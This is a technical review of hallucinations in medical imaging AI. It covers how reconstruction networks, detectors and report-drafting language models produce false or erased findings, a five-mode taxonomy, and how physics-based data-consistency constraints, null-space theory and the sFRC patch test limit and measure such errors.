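# Mitigating hallucination in medical imaging AI: physics-based constraints, chain-of-thought prompting and radiologist review, alone and combined

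## What is a hallucination in medical imaging AI, and where does it arise?

Medical imaging AI is software that helps to produce, read or describe X-rays, CT and MRI scans and nuclear medicine images. Much of it relies on neural networks, which learn patterns from large collections of examples. A hallucination is an error in which the software produces plausible image content or text that the patient's data do not support. For example, it might add an extra loop of bowel to a CT image or describe fluid around a lung that has none. Radiologists have always worked with imperfect images and missed some findings, but hallucinations add a difficulty because they look right and so don't prompt a second look.

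The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices onto the market, most of them for radiology, according to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), which FDA staff wrote in their own names. Some of these devices look for disease in a finished image. Others help make the image, and a radiologist who does not know that such software has run is less likely to suspect its failures. Language models that draft reports come after both. An error at one stage can pass into the next, so it helps to follow a single scan all the way through.

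### One scan, from signal to report

Take a patient who has an MRI of the brain. The scanner records radio signals, and the record, known as k-space, holds the spatial frequencies of the image: some of the numbers describe broad changes in brightness, others fine edges. Physicists write the relation between image and record as

y = Ax + noise

where x is the image, y is the set of measurements, and A is the forward model, the operation that predicts the measurements from the image. In MRI, A is in essence a Fourier transform followed by a selection of the frequencies that the scanner had time to record. In CT, A describes X-rays crossing the body at many angles. Reconstruction means working backwards from y to x.

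Reconstructing an image from a full set of measurements is routine. But collecting a full set takes longer in an MRI scanner and exposes the patient to more radiation in a CT scanner, so hospitals would like to use fewer measurements. An MRI scan with 8-fold acceleration records roughly an eighth of k-space. Many different images then fit the same measurements, because they differ only in the null space, the part of the image that the scanner cannot measure. The reconstruction method has to choose among them using information that doesn't come from the patient's scan. Older methods used a handwritten rule, such as favouring smooth images. A neural network uses a prior learned from other people's scans. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) describes this as compensating for lost information with data that are not specific to the patient. If the patient has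 something rare, the prior may be wrong about the part of the image that matters for diagnosis.

Related networks remove noise from a finished image or sharpen it. Some convert one kind of scan into another, such as an MRI into a synthetic PET image, although PET shows metabolism and MRI mostly shows anatomy.

The brain image may then go to a detector, which is a network trained on labelled scans. The detector returns a mark or a score, such as a box around a possible lesion. It does not alter the image, so the radiologist can look inside the box and disagree.

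A vision-language model drafts a report from an image and usually some text, such as the reason for the scan. One part converts the image into numbers, and another, a large language model, generates words that are likely given those numbers and the words so far. Likely words can be false, as Granstedt and colleagues point out, and the gap between likely and true is widest for rare conditions. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, add that errors can arise in either part, because the model may misread the image or describe a correct reading wrongly. Some hospitals and researchers also use language models that receive no image and propose diagnoses from findings that a radiologist types in.

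The radiologist comes last and sees the image, the detector's marks and the draft. Radiologists do not read k-space, so they can check the draft against the image but have nothing on the screen to check the image against.

### Where authors draw the line

Scanners produced false features long before AI. Metal implants cause streaks in CT images, and patient movement blurs MRI scans. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), a paper by FDA staff, notes that medical professionals can often recognise such artefacts but may mistake hallucinations for real anatomy unless they have the true image to compare.

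Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a *plausible* error and illustrate this with two CT images. In the first, lines run across the picture because the scanner covered only a limited range of angles, and nobody would mistake them for organs. An AI model produced the second by sharpening a version of the scan with a quarter of the resolution. It looks like an ordinary abdomen, and only a comparison with the fully measured image reveals that the model added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. Both images contain serious errors, but only the second contains hallucinations by this definition.

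Granstedt and colleagues base the definition on plausibility because an AI system that makes fewer serious errors than the older method could still leave patients worse off if its errors are the kind that clinicians do not catch. They illustrate this with a mock diagram and have not measured it, but the argument explains why counting errors is not enough. Under this definition, whether an error is a hallucination depends on who is looking. An invented diagnosis in a summary of a patient's records may convince every doctor except the one who knows the patient well. Granstedt and colleagues accept this and leave measuring the threshold to others. *Hallucinations and Constraints* (2026), which covers software that follows the steps of an operation, goes further and argues that each imaging problem needs its own definition.

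Researchers disagree about whether removing a real structure from an image counts as hallucination. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, written by FDA staff, counts both additions of false structure and removals of true structure. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), a position paper known as the DREAM report, reserves the word for fabricated abnormalities or artefacts that look real. If the software replaces a lesion with normal-looking tissue, the report calls that an illusion, and it uses "delusion" for large, dreamlike errors such as an additional organ.

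The narrow usage separates two errors that have the same cause and are equally hard to see. When a network replaces a metastasis with healthy-looking liver, that liver is plausible content without support in the patient's data. So it makes sense to call an erasure from an image a hallucination, and to keep the word omission for a real finding that a detector or a report leaves out. The distinction matters in practice because a radiologist who looks at the scan can still find what a report omitted, but can't find a lesion that the image no longer shows.

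Researchers also disagree about whether only AI can hallucinate. Some restrict the term to AI, but Xia and colleagues cite a paper on tomographic reconstruction by Bhadra, Kelkar and others that applies it to any false structure in a reconstructed image, whatever method produced it. The difference matters little here, but the broader definition is a useful reminder that hand-crafted priors can also produce false structures.

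A detector's false positives seem better classed as detection errors than as hallucinations, though they still belong in any account of what can go wrong. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026), a review of five types of imaging, includes the false alarms of chest X-ray detectors in its evidence on hallucination. Salehi and colleagues also list false positives and false negatives under "pathological hallucinations", though they are writing about language models. The argument for including detector errors is that a false positive indicates disease the patient does not have, and the kind of network responsible makes no difference to the patient. But a detector typically produces a score, and someone chooses the score at which it raises a flag. Lowering that threshold makes the software find more disease and raise more false alarms, while raising it reduces both.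 No such setting controls whether an invented loop of bowel appears in an image. The detector also leaves the image unchanged, so anyone can still inspect the doubtful shadow. And if every false positive counts as a hallucination, any study in which radiologists dismissed false alarms becomes a study of "hallucination reduction", even if nothing in it generated an image or a sentence.

### Five failure modes

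Sorting the errors by the stage at which they arise, and by what a person would have to check in order to catch them, gives five modes:

1. Structure that the software invents or erases in an image.
2. A detector's false or missed finding.
3. A report statement with no support in the image.
4. A wrong inference or medical fact drawn from correct findings.
5. Invented details, such as the side of the body, a measurement or a comparison with a scan that does not exist.

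Delfino and colleagues clearly demonstrate mode 1. They took a brain scan from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data, added a simulated lesion, and reconstructed the scan both conventionally and with a neural network. Both images showed the lesion at 4-fold acceleration, but it disappeared from both at 8-fold. The conventional 8-fold image was so poor that a radiologist would easily have recognised the problem, while the network's image showed convincing brain tissue where the lesion should have been and looked good enough for diagnosis.

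AI has also added false findings to images of real patients. Delfino and colleagues describe a 30-year-old man whose hip MRI, after reconstruction by neural networks, showed cartilage damage that was not there. Xia and colleagues show a synthetic PET image, made from an MRI, with falsely raised glucose uptake in part of the brain, an error that could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

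The usual image scores, such as root mean squared error, structural similarity (SSIM) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), do not reliably detect these errors. They compare an image with a reference over all its pixels, and a small lesion occupies very few of them. In the simulated-lesion experiment, the network's 8-fold image lacked the lesion but had a lower pixel error than the conventional 4-fold image that showed it. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* reports hallucinations in images with high SSIM scores. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, a review, adds that many of the best entries in that competition hallucinated, and that some turned abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones.

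Human ratings of image quality can mislead in the same way. Delfino and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which three readers looked for liver metastases on CT. The readers rated the AI-reconstructed images slightly higher for quality than conventional ones (3.6 out of 5, against 3.4) but found fewer tumours on them (136 of 161, against 159). The AI images also used a lower radiation dose, so the study cannot show how much of the loss was due to the AI, but it does show that readers can rate images higher and still find fewer tumours on them.

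For mode 2, Alshahrani and Behzad describe a Dutch study of 25,104 chest radiographs. Software flagged 5,289 of them for findings the report might have missed, and radiologists confirmed 47 of those flags as clinically relevant. The other flags were not all inventions, since a flag can point to something real but harmless. The opposite failure is when the software misses a nodule, which the radiologist then has to find unaided.

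Mode 3 is what most people mean when they say a chatbot hallucinates. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, reported fluid around the lungs on normal chest radiographs, according to Alshahrani and Behzad. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested several general-purpose models and found fabricated imaging findings in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments (74.4%). When the researchers supplied clinical context along with the image, the share fell from 81.4% (1,026 of 1,260) to 67.4% (849 of 1,260), but this doesn't show whether the models read the images better or only guessed better from the patient's history. The models included Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced several times, so the percentages describe a past generation. In an extreme form of this failure, reported in Futurism's *AI Fata Morgana*, Stanford researchers obtained detailed descriptions of scans they had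 never supplied.

Omissions in a report need to be counted separately from invented findings. In *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, GPT-4 called 18 of 111 abnormal cases normal and named the wrong disease in another 40. It described disease in 61 of 105 normal cases. A single error rate would have hidden that the model invented disease much more often than it overlooked it, and a clinic would need to guard against these two errors in different ways.

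In mode 4, the model gets medical facts wrong even though the imaging findings are correct. For *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists described findings in words and asked GPT-4 for likely diagnoses. They classed 23 of its responses (7.4%) as hallucinations. For example, GPT-4 confused which bone lesions look dense on an X-ray and which look lucent, and it gave wrong features for aortic dissection. These errors belong in a separate category because they conflict with medical knowledge, not with the patient's scan, so checking the image will not expose them. The errors in this study did not make the lists of diagnoses worse, but a trainee relying on the explanations would have learned something false.

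Mode 5 covers false details in an otherwise sound finding or report. Salehi and colleagues give the example of a 4.1 cm lesion that the report puts at 3.2 cm. A radiologist who glances at the scan will see a lesion, as described, and may well not measure it again, even though the size of a tumour can decide whether treatment seems to be working. They also describe work on chest X-ray models that referred to earlier examinations when there were none, an error that a reader can catch only by checking the archive. Additional training cut these spurious mentions by a factor of 4.8. The models probably learned to make them from their training reports, where phrases such as "unchanged since the last examination" are common because radiologists constantly compare a scan with the previous one.

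Published hallucination rates are hard to compare for this reason. Salehi and colleagues quote a range of 8–15% for current systems and attribute the spread partly to different counting methods. The 7.4% and 74.4% above differ by a factor of ten, but one study gave GPT-4 correct findings and the other required models to read the image themselves, so neither figure is a general hallucination rate for medical AI.

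### Four ways of classifying the errors

Researchers have proposed several classifications, and summaries of them do not always agree with the originals. Brooks and Anastasio sort hallucinations by origin. Alshahrani and Behzad say that this taxonomy separates errors due to corrupt or unrepresentative training data from "confabulation", in which a model generates content that corresponds to nothing in the image. RSNA (2026), the radiological society whose journal published the taxonomy, describes what is almost certainly the same article as separating unsound reasoning from irrelevant or misleading inputs. The two descriptions differ because training data shape a model before anyone uses it, while a misleading input may be a poor image given to a well-trained model. The publisher's description is brief, but it probably deserves more trust.

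Alshahrani and Behzad's review is less accurate about the DREAM report, by Xia and colleagues. It presents the report as a set of risk categories for nuclear medicine that includes errors in measured tracer uptake, but Xia and colleagues do not count purely quantitative errors, in which intensities shift but no new structure appears, as hallucinations. The review also credits the report with a distinction between "factual" and "faithfulness" hallucinations, which Xia and colleagues mention only as background from research on language. Their own contribution is to distinguish between hallucination, illusion and delusion, and to describe causes in the data, the learning process and the design of the model.

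MediHall grades the errors of vision-language models by clinical severity, on the principle that an error that changes treatment should count more than one that does not. Alshahrani and Behzad list its five tiers as catastrophic, serious, moderate, "minor-significant" and minor, but the exact names may not be reliable, given their treatment of the DREAM report.

Granstedt and colleagues use only two grades, impactful and benign, for both images and text. Hallucinations vary widely even within images. Kelkar, who co-wrote the tomography paper, told the Beckman Institute (2022) that a hallucination could be a slight imperfection at the edge of a tissue or an entire additional fold of the brain. A severity scale can also obscure later harm. Granstedt and colleagues caution that a benign error may stay in the patient's record and become impactful when another doctor relies on it for a different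 decision.

If a network erased a liver metastasis from a scan, each scheme would treat the error differently. Granstedt and colleagues would call it an impactful hallucination. Xia and colleagues would call it an illusion, which is clinically important but outside their definition of hallucination. MediHall could grade the error only after a model had written a report from the scan, and Brooks and Anastasio would ask where the error came from. None of these schemes is enough to tell which remedy could have kept the lesion in the image, because that depends on the stage at which the error arose.

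### Where the three remedies act

Physics-based constraints act during image reconstruction. Developers build the forward model into the network so that the image it produces has to agree with what the scanner measured. Chain-of-thought prompting acts during text generation, by instructing a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Radiologist review acts on the finished output. A clinician must accept, edit or reject that output before anyone relies on it, though people tend to accept what a machine proposes (automation bias).

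Alshahrani and Behzad conclude that the three remedies address different failure modes and are effective in combination. The pipeline supports the first claim. A constraint on the reconstruction can act only on mode 1, because it is applied before any detector or language model runs. Prompting can affect modes 3 to 5 at most. If a lesion has vanished from the image, the model will reason about the wrong image, however carefully it reasons. Only review could in principle reach every mode, but for mode 1 the reviewer needs another image for comparison, which the workflow does not normally provide. Experiments are needed to determine whether the remedies work better together than separately.

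## How do physics-based constraints work, and what can they not rule out?

Developers can test a reconstructed image against the patient's own data by applying the forward model, A, to the image. This gives the measurements that the scanner would have recorded if the image were correct. If the real measurements differ from these by more than noise can explain, the image is wrong somewhere. A physics-based constraint requires the reconstruction software to produce an image whose predicted measurements match the real ones, exactly or approximately. This requirement is called data consistency. The test detects only errors that would have changed the measurements, so the errors it can detect depend on what the scanner recorded.

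### What the scanner leaves open

In MRI, A includes the sensitivity of each receiver coil as well as the Fourier transform and the selection of frequencies, according to *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*. The selection loses information. For example, if a single-coil scan of a 320 by 320 pixel image records every third line of k-space, it supplies about 34,000 numbers for 102,400 unknown pixel values, so infinitely many images fit the data. Extra coils help because each picks up the signal from a different position, but accelerated scans often still provide too few independent equations to determine the image.

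Low-dose CT poses a different problem. A CT scanner takes around 1,000 X-ray projections as it turns around the patient (Cobo, Corral Fontecha and colleagues, 2025, *Physical foundations for trustworthy medical imaging*). A low-dose scan can keep all of these projections but use fewer X-rays for each, which makes every measurement noisier. Filtered back projection, the classical formula for turning projections into an image, then gives a much poorer picture, and noise can swamp the faint signals that carry fine detail.

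Before neural networks, reconstruction software commonly handled both problems by searching for the image that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The term ‖Ax − y‖² measures how badly an image fits the measurements. R(x) expresses the prior as a penalty on images that look wrong, and λ sets the balance between the two. If two images fit the measurements equally well, the choice between them depends only on R. A learned R usually gives a better choice than a handwritten one, but it adds no new information about the patient. Granstedt and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of imaging systems that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail the device did not measure.

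### Four ways to build the physics in

Software labeled "physics-informed" uses A in different ways, some of which protect an individual patient much less than others.

The weakest constraint puts the physics into the training loss, the score that a network learns to minimise. During training, the developer calculates the measurements that each of the network's images would produce and penalises any mismatch with the real ones. One version needs no fully sampled scans, which is useful where they are impossible to obtain. The scanner records the same object twice with different sets of frequencies, the network reconstructs an image from one record, and the loss measures how well that image predicts the other. But once training ends, nothing checks a new patient's image against the measurements it came from. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) describes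 networks trained with such a loss as staying close to the measured data, but the loss can only enforce this on the training scans, so there is no assurance that it holds for a patient unlike those in the training set.

An unrolled network uses the patient's measurements during reconstruction. Developers take an iterative algorithm, fix the number of steps, and insert a neural network into each step. In the variational network, an early design for MRI, one step is

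xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

The bracket contains the difference between the predicted and real measurements. Aᴴ, the conjugate transpose of A, converts this difference into a correction to the image, and ηₜ, which is learned in training, controls the size of the correction. CNNₜ is a convolutional network that removes noise and artefacts. Every step therefore uses both the patient's measurements, y, and the network's output. Nothing in the formula forces the final image to match y exactly.

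Projection forces a match by moving the network's image to the nearest image that fits the measurements. This is easy with a single MRI coil. The software transforms the image into k-space, overwrites the sampled frequencies with the scanner's recorded values, and transforms it back. CT has no such shortcut. Haltmeier and Hwang note that the general case needs an iterative calculation, which takes a lot of computation to repeat throughout training but is practical for a network that is already trained.

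Diffusion models, a newer method, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, using a network trained on clean scans. To reconstruct a particular scan, the software adds a correction based on Aᴴ(Ax − y) at each step, which brings the image closer to the patient's measurements. Because developers can train the network on fully sampled images without reference to A, the same model can reconstruct scans with different sampling patterns.

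Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, analysed the prior and the measurement correction separately to find out where hallucinations enter. The prior can propose unsupported content before the measurement correction acts, and the correction has little effect on details that the measurements y barely constrain. In one example, a widely used diffusion method added part of a pair of glasses when it sharpened a blurred photograph of a face. Their remedy therefore changes the prior's step and leaves the measurement correction alone. They tested everyday photographs, not scans, but their analysis does not depend on what the picture shows.

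It matters to the patient whether the software compares the image with that patient's measurements, y, while making it. Unrolled networks, projection and diffusion guidance make this comparison, but a loss used only in training does not. Projection is a hard constraint, meaning the finished image must fit the measurements. Unrolled networks and diffusion guidance usually impose soft constraints, which reduce the mismatch without removing it, though a developer can add a projection at the end.

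None of these methods works for software that receives only a finished image, because it has no measured data y to compare the image with. The problem is worse for software that converts one kind of scan into another, since nobody measured the image it is supposed to produce. Granstedt and colleagues advise against using generative models to make a CT image from a PET scan because the physics of the two differ so much that the training data cannot determine a unique answer.

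### Why a perfect fit can still be wrong

*Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018) introduced networks that preserve data consistency by construction. For noise-free measurements, the idea comes down to this formula for the finished image x̂:

x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)f(y)

Here f(y) is the image that the network proposes, and I is the identity, which leaves an image unchanged. A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and A⁺y is the image with the smallest sum of squared pixel values among those that fit the measurements y. A⁺A keeps the part of an image that the scanner can measure, so I − A⁺A keeps only the null-space part. A turns everything in the null space into zero, so applying A to x̂ returns y whatever image the network proposes. The measurements determine only A⁺y, so the null-space part of x̂ comes entirely from the network.

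For example, if a scanner measures x1 + x2 and x3 in a three-pixel image, and the true image is (2, 2, 5), the measurements are y = (4, 5). These measurements don't determine how the 4 divides between the first two pixels, so the scanner's null space contains every change that adds an amount to one of those pixels and subtracts the same amount from the other.

If a network proposes (4, 1, 5), the image would produce the measurements (5, 5), so the software can detect that it is wrong. Projection removes the excess of 1 by subtracting half from each of the first two pixels, which gives (3.5, 0.5, 5). The new image fits the data exactly, but the first pixel is still brighter than the second by 3, although the two are equal in the patient. The constraint leaves this false contrast unchanged, even if it looks like a lesion.

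If a network outputs (4, 0, 5), the image passes the test without correction because it matches the measurements (4, 5) exactly. Yet its squared error from the true image is 8, compared with 5 for (4, 1, 5), which failed the test. A small mismatch with the measurements therefore does not show that an image is accurate.

The same ambiguity can let a network erase a real lesion. If the patient's true image were (4, 0, 5), with a bright lesion in the first pixel, a network biased towards uniform tissue might return (2, 2, 5), which also fits the measurements. But the scanner measures the third pixel directly, so if a network returned (2, 2, 9), projection would restore the 5.

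Haltmeier and Hwang use this division in their informal definition of hallucination. They call added features that contradict the measurements unacceptable, since the measurements are the only information about the patient. Added features that agree with the measurements but do not follow from them are "to some extent, unavoidable", because every reconstruction method has to put something in the null space. A change that correctly removes an artefact from one class of images may be a hallucination in another.

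They also prove that null-space networks converge, meaning that the reconstruction approaches the true image if a classical method supplies the starting image and the noise shrinks towards zero. They conclude that such learned methods are as reliable as classical ones. The comparison is fair, but the guarantee covers only true images whose null-space part the network would fill in correctly, and it holds for any values of the network's weights, trained or not. A network that always assigned all of the toy scanner's 4 to the first pixel would satisfy the theorem, but it would be right only for patients whose second pixel is empty. The proof does rule out one kind of instability. But whether the network suits a given patient depends on its training data, and the theorem assumes nothing about that data.

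### Hallucination maps

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) had already defined two hallucination maps, one for each part of the image. The measurement-space map is the measurable part of the reconstruction minus the image that the pseudoinverse gives. For the toy output (4, 1, 5), this is (2.5, 2.5, 5) − (2, 2, 5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is the error that projection removes. The null-space map is the reconstructed null-space part minus the true one. For the same output, this is the false contrast, (1.5, −1.5, 0).

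Software can calculate the measurement-space map for any patient, which is why Bhadra and colleagues say that a data-consistency constraint can remedy errors in the measurement space without prior knowledge of the object. Nothing equivalent exists for the null space, because its map requires the true image, which hospitals don't have.

The test of the maps used a simulated single-coil MRI scanner with 3-fold undersampling. It compared a U-Net (a common type of image network) trained on 2,500 adult brain images with two methods that use no training images. One minimises the mismatch with the data plus a penalty on abrupt changes in brightness. The other, called deep image prior, fits an untrained network to the single scan being reconstructed. The test images came from 69 adult scans and 69 scans from a dataset of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery.

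The U-Net did best on the adult scans. Its median structural similarity to the true image was 0.84, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods, measured in the regions where each method's map showed structured errors. Its lead disappeared on the children's scans (0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76), and in one example it produced distinct false structures that the other two did not. The comparison methods also made errors in the null space, even though both include a term that favours images consistent with the measurements. The scanner was a simplified simulation, so the results are weak evidence of how a clinical system would perform, but they show how much the null-space part depends on whether the patient resembles the training set.

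The maps can also miss errors. Bhadra and colleagues treated the plain pseudoinverse image as free of hallucination because it uses no prior, so their null-space map ignores every pixel where the reconstruction's null-space part is zero. If the truth is (4, 0, 5) and the software returns the pseudoinverse image (2, 2, 5), the map is blank even though the lesion is missing. The maps also exclude false structure that comes from something other than the prior. In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false feature because the simulation included phase errors that their forward model did not. A radiologist would want to know about that feature regardless of its cause.

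### What noise adds

Noise makes the invisible part of the image larger. Suppose the toy scanner gains a third reading, equal to 0.01 × (x1 − x2). Without noise, this would eliminate the null space, because there are now three independent equations for three unknowns. The true image (2, 2, 5) would give a third reading of 0, and the false image (4, 0, 5) would give 0.04. If the noise is typically around 0.05, the reading cannot separate them. Solving for x1 − x2 means dividing the reading by 0.01, which turns a noise of 0.05 into an error of 5.

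Bhadra and colleagues deal with this by discarding the directions in which the scanner responds too weakly to give a stable answer. Their "generalised null space" combines the true null space with these directions, which are measurable in principle but lost in practice. It is more relevant than the true null space to low-dose CT, where a scanner may take every projection, yet the reconstruction of a small, faint lesion may still depend on the prior.

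An exact fit to y is also undesirable because it reproduces the noise in y. Many methods therefore accept any image whose predicted measurements lie within the expected noise of the real ones. Haltmeier and Hwang acknowledge that a strict null-space constraint may be too restrictive when there is noise or when A is inaccurate, because the network can't repair any part of the image that the starting method got wrong. They point to relaxed versions that allow small corrections there as well.

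In their own small experiment, the researchers trained two networks on synthetic images of a striped square, using noisy and incomplete measurements. One network could alter the whole image and the other only the null space. On new striped squares, the unconstrained network was clearly better, with a PSNR of 19.2 decibels against 15.9, and the constrained network hardly improved on the classical starting image (15.5). On plain grey squares, which were absent from the training images, the constrained network reached 27.3 decibels, while the unconstrained one reached only 19.8, below the classical image at 23.7. Presumably training had biased the unconstrained network towards stripes. Structural similarity did not show the same reversal, and the experiment used 20 test images of 64 by 64 pixels for each condition, so it illustrates a trade-off but can't show how large it would be in a scanner.

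Relaxing the constraint also guards against errors in the forward model A, which is only partly known if the patient moves during an MRI scan or the magnetic field is uneven. In those cases, a hard constraint makes the image agree with the wrong physics. However, relaxing the constraint gives the network some freedom in the part of the image that could have been checked against the data.

### The theoretical limits

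Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) turned these observations into general theorems in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. They assume additive noise no larger than some bound ε and allow any continuous forward model, linear or not. They also assume a set of realistic images, which for a brain scanner would contain every plausible brain, healthy or diseased. Most of the results concern software that returns only realistic images that fit the measurements to within ε.

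The central quantity is the size of the feasible set, which contains all realistic images that could have produced the measurements. In the toy case, if we ignore noise and count any image without negative values as realistic, the measurements (4, 5) allow everything from (0, 4, 5) to (4, 0, 5). These two extremes are about 5.7 apart, so any single image the software returns is at least 2.8 away from one of them. The midpoint (2, 2, 5) has the smallest worst-case error, but it is still 2.8 away from both extremes. A better network cannot lower that minimum, because it depends only on the scanner and the set of realistic images.

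Iagaru and colleagues study a kind of hallucination they call detail transfer, in which software adds a realistic detail to the image of a patient who does not have it. They prove that if the software satisfies data consistency, adding the detail can change the noise-free measurements by at most 2ε. This is because the real measurements lie within ε of what the true image predicts, and the reconstruction's predicted measurements lie within ε of the real ones. A working constraint therefore excludes any invented structure that would clearly change the measurements. The detail also cannot be larger than the feasible set.

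The other main theorem applies to any size smaller than half the width of the feasible set. If consistent software returns a single image, or several that differ by no more than that size, there is a feasible true image on which it hallucinates a detail of that size. This holds for classical methods as well as neural networks. It also holds for software whose output barely changes when noise changes the measurements, so training a network to be stable does not protect against hallucination.

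The paper calls the transfer of small details inevitable, in the sense that the theorem proves a patient could exist for whom the image would be false. The theorem doesn't give the probability that this patient is the one in the scanner, and a detail that is mathematically large may not matter for diagnosis. The limit also depends on the set of realistic images. If no patient ever had the anatomy (4, 0, 5), that image would not belong to the set and the limit would shrink. Nobody can write down the full set for human anatomy, which is wide partly because of rare diseases.

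There are still two ways around the limit. Software can return several images that differ as much as the data allow, which shows the uncertainty but leaves the radiologist to decide what to do with it. Alternatively, the hospital can take more measurements or reduce the noise.

Another theorem shows how accuracy on some patients can cause hallucination in others. Suppose a network reconstructs images of patients with a certain lesion almost perfectly, and the lesion barely changes the measurements. An otherwise identical patient without the lesion produces almost the same measurements, so the network gives them almost the same image. In the toy example, a network trained on many patients with values (4, 0, 5) will reconstruct them flawlessly, but it will also give that image to the patient whose true values are (2, 2, 5).

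Iagaru and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how noise affects hallucination. They trained the same network three times to sharpen blurred digits, once without noise and twice with increasing amounts of it, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. They inspected 100 reconstructions from each version. The version trained without noise produced no hallucinations and reconstructed even the missing digits well. Hallucinations appeared with noise and became more frequent as it increased, yet they report that the reconstructions from the noise-trained versions were consistent with their inputs. The task is far from radiology, but the results suggest that gaps in the training data do most harm when the measurements are poor.

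Calculating the limit for real scans is harder. Their algorithm searches a dataset for different images that could explain the same measurements, and in fastMRI it rarely finds any. Even when it does, its estimate of the feasible set's width is only a lower bound, because the dataset never contains every possible patient.

They propose a more practical test for a single doubtful finding. If a radiologist suspects that the software invented a cyst, an analyst takes normal tissue from another image, works out what change would replace the cyst with it, keeps only the null-space part of that change, and blends it into the reconstruction. If the cyst disappears and the result still looks realistic, the measurements are compatible with a patient who has no cyst. If the cyst remains, or the image becomes implausible, the measurements support the presence of a cyst. In the toy scanner, an analyst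 could remove all the contrast between the first two pixels but could not change the third. The test requires a known, linear forward model and someone who can apply it, and the result depends on the replacement tissue the analyst chooses. But it could give the radiologist a comparison image, which ordinary reading does not provide.

### Which failure modes the constraints reach

Physics-based constraints address only part of mode 1 among the five failure modes. They can prevent software from adding or erasing structure if this would change the measurements by more than the noise, provided that the forward model is correct and the software applies the constraint to each patient's data. They cannot prevent these errors when the structure lies in the null space or is hidden by noise, which is also where the software has to rely most on its prior.

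The other four modes arise after reconstruction. The equation y = Ax + noise relates an image to measurements and has no term for the report's text, so a data-consistency check would give the same result whatever the report said. If the image contains a false lesion that fits the measurements, a report that describes the lesion correctly will pass any check that compares only the text with the image.

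## How much do physics-based constraints reduce hallucination in experiments?

The most direct test of a physics-based constraint would be to reconstruct the same scans with and without it and count the hallucinations in each set of images. Developers more often report PSNR and SSIM, which barely register the loss of a small lesion. For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

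where MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. Suppose a 320 by 320 pixel image contains a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that is brighter than its surroundings by 0.2. A conventional reconstruction shows the lesion but has a typical error of 0.03 in every pixel, which gives a PSNR of 30.5 decibels (dB). A network then cuts the typical error to 0.02 and erases the lesion, and its PSNR is 33.6 dB. If the network had kept the lesion, it would have scored 34.0 dB, so losing the one thing the radiologist was looking for costs 0.4 dB.

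Similar errors occurred with real scans in the second fastMRI challenge, the 2020 competition in which some images had high SSIM scores despite hallucinations. One example, reproduced in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026), has an extra sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface. According to *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, the top models were all networks trained end to end, a class that includes unrolled networks, which use the patient's measurements at every step. But the competition compared complete methods rather than testing one method with and without its physics, so we can't tell from the results how much the physics helped.

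### Counting false structures patch by patch

The FDA staff who wrote *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* developed a way to count suspect regions. They start from two observations. Hallucinations that escape the eye are usually small, so a score for the whole image dilutes them. They also tend to appear at intermediate spatial frequencies, because even an undersampled scan records the broad shapes, while noise dominates the finest detail. The method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), works as follows:

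1. The analyst obtains a reference image by applying a classical formula to a complete scan of the same patient.
2. The software cuts the reference and the AI image into matching patches and takes the Fourier transform of each patch. It sorts the frequencies into rings, from broad shapes at the centre to fine detail at the edge.
3. For each ring, the software calculates how well the two patches agree.
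4. It finds the frequency at which the agreement drops below a threshold, and flags the patch if this frequency is lower than a chosen cut-off.

The measure of agreement for a ring q is

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and each sum runs over the frequencies in the ring. A value of 1 means that the patches contain the same pattern at that scale, and a value near 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

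To set the cut-off for CT, the FDA researchers consulted a medical officer, marked plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted shapes in five AI images, and chose a value that caught all three kinds. It was 0.33 cycles per millimetre, a little above the 0.26 that remains when software shrinks the image 4-fold. A higher cut-off flags more patches, so the resulting "hallucination rate" can only be interpreted alongside the cut-off. The five images also came from the same patient as the test images, so the CT results are weak evidence about other patients.

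The CT test used two generative adversarial networks, each of which pairs a network that makes images with a second that learns to tell them from real ones. Both had to restore 188 shrunken CT images to full resolution. The MRI test used four pediatric brain scans, undersampled 3-fold.

| Task and method | PSNR (dB) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, simple interpolation | 32.86 | 39.0% |
| CT, older network (SRGAN) | 33.72 | 787 of 12,032 (6.5%) |
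| CT, newer network (SR-WGAN) | 36.05 | 901 of 12,032 (7.5%) |
| MRI, full scan, inverse Fourier transform | 30.54 | 2 of 196 (1.0%) |
| MRI, 3-fold, inverse Fourier transform | 27.67 | 60 of 196 (30.6%) |
| MRI, 3-fold, U-Net | 28.18 | 43 of 196 (21.9%) |
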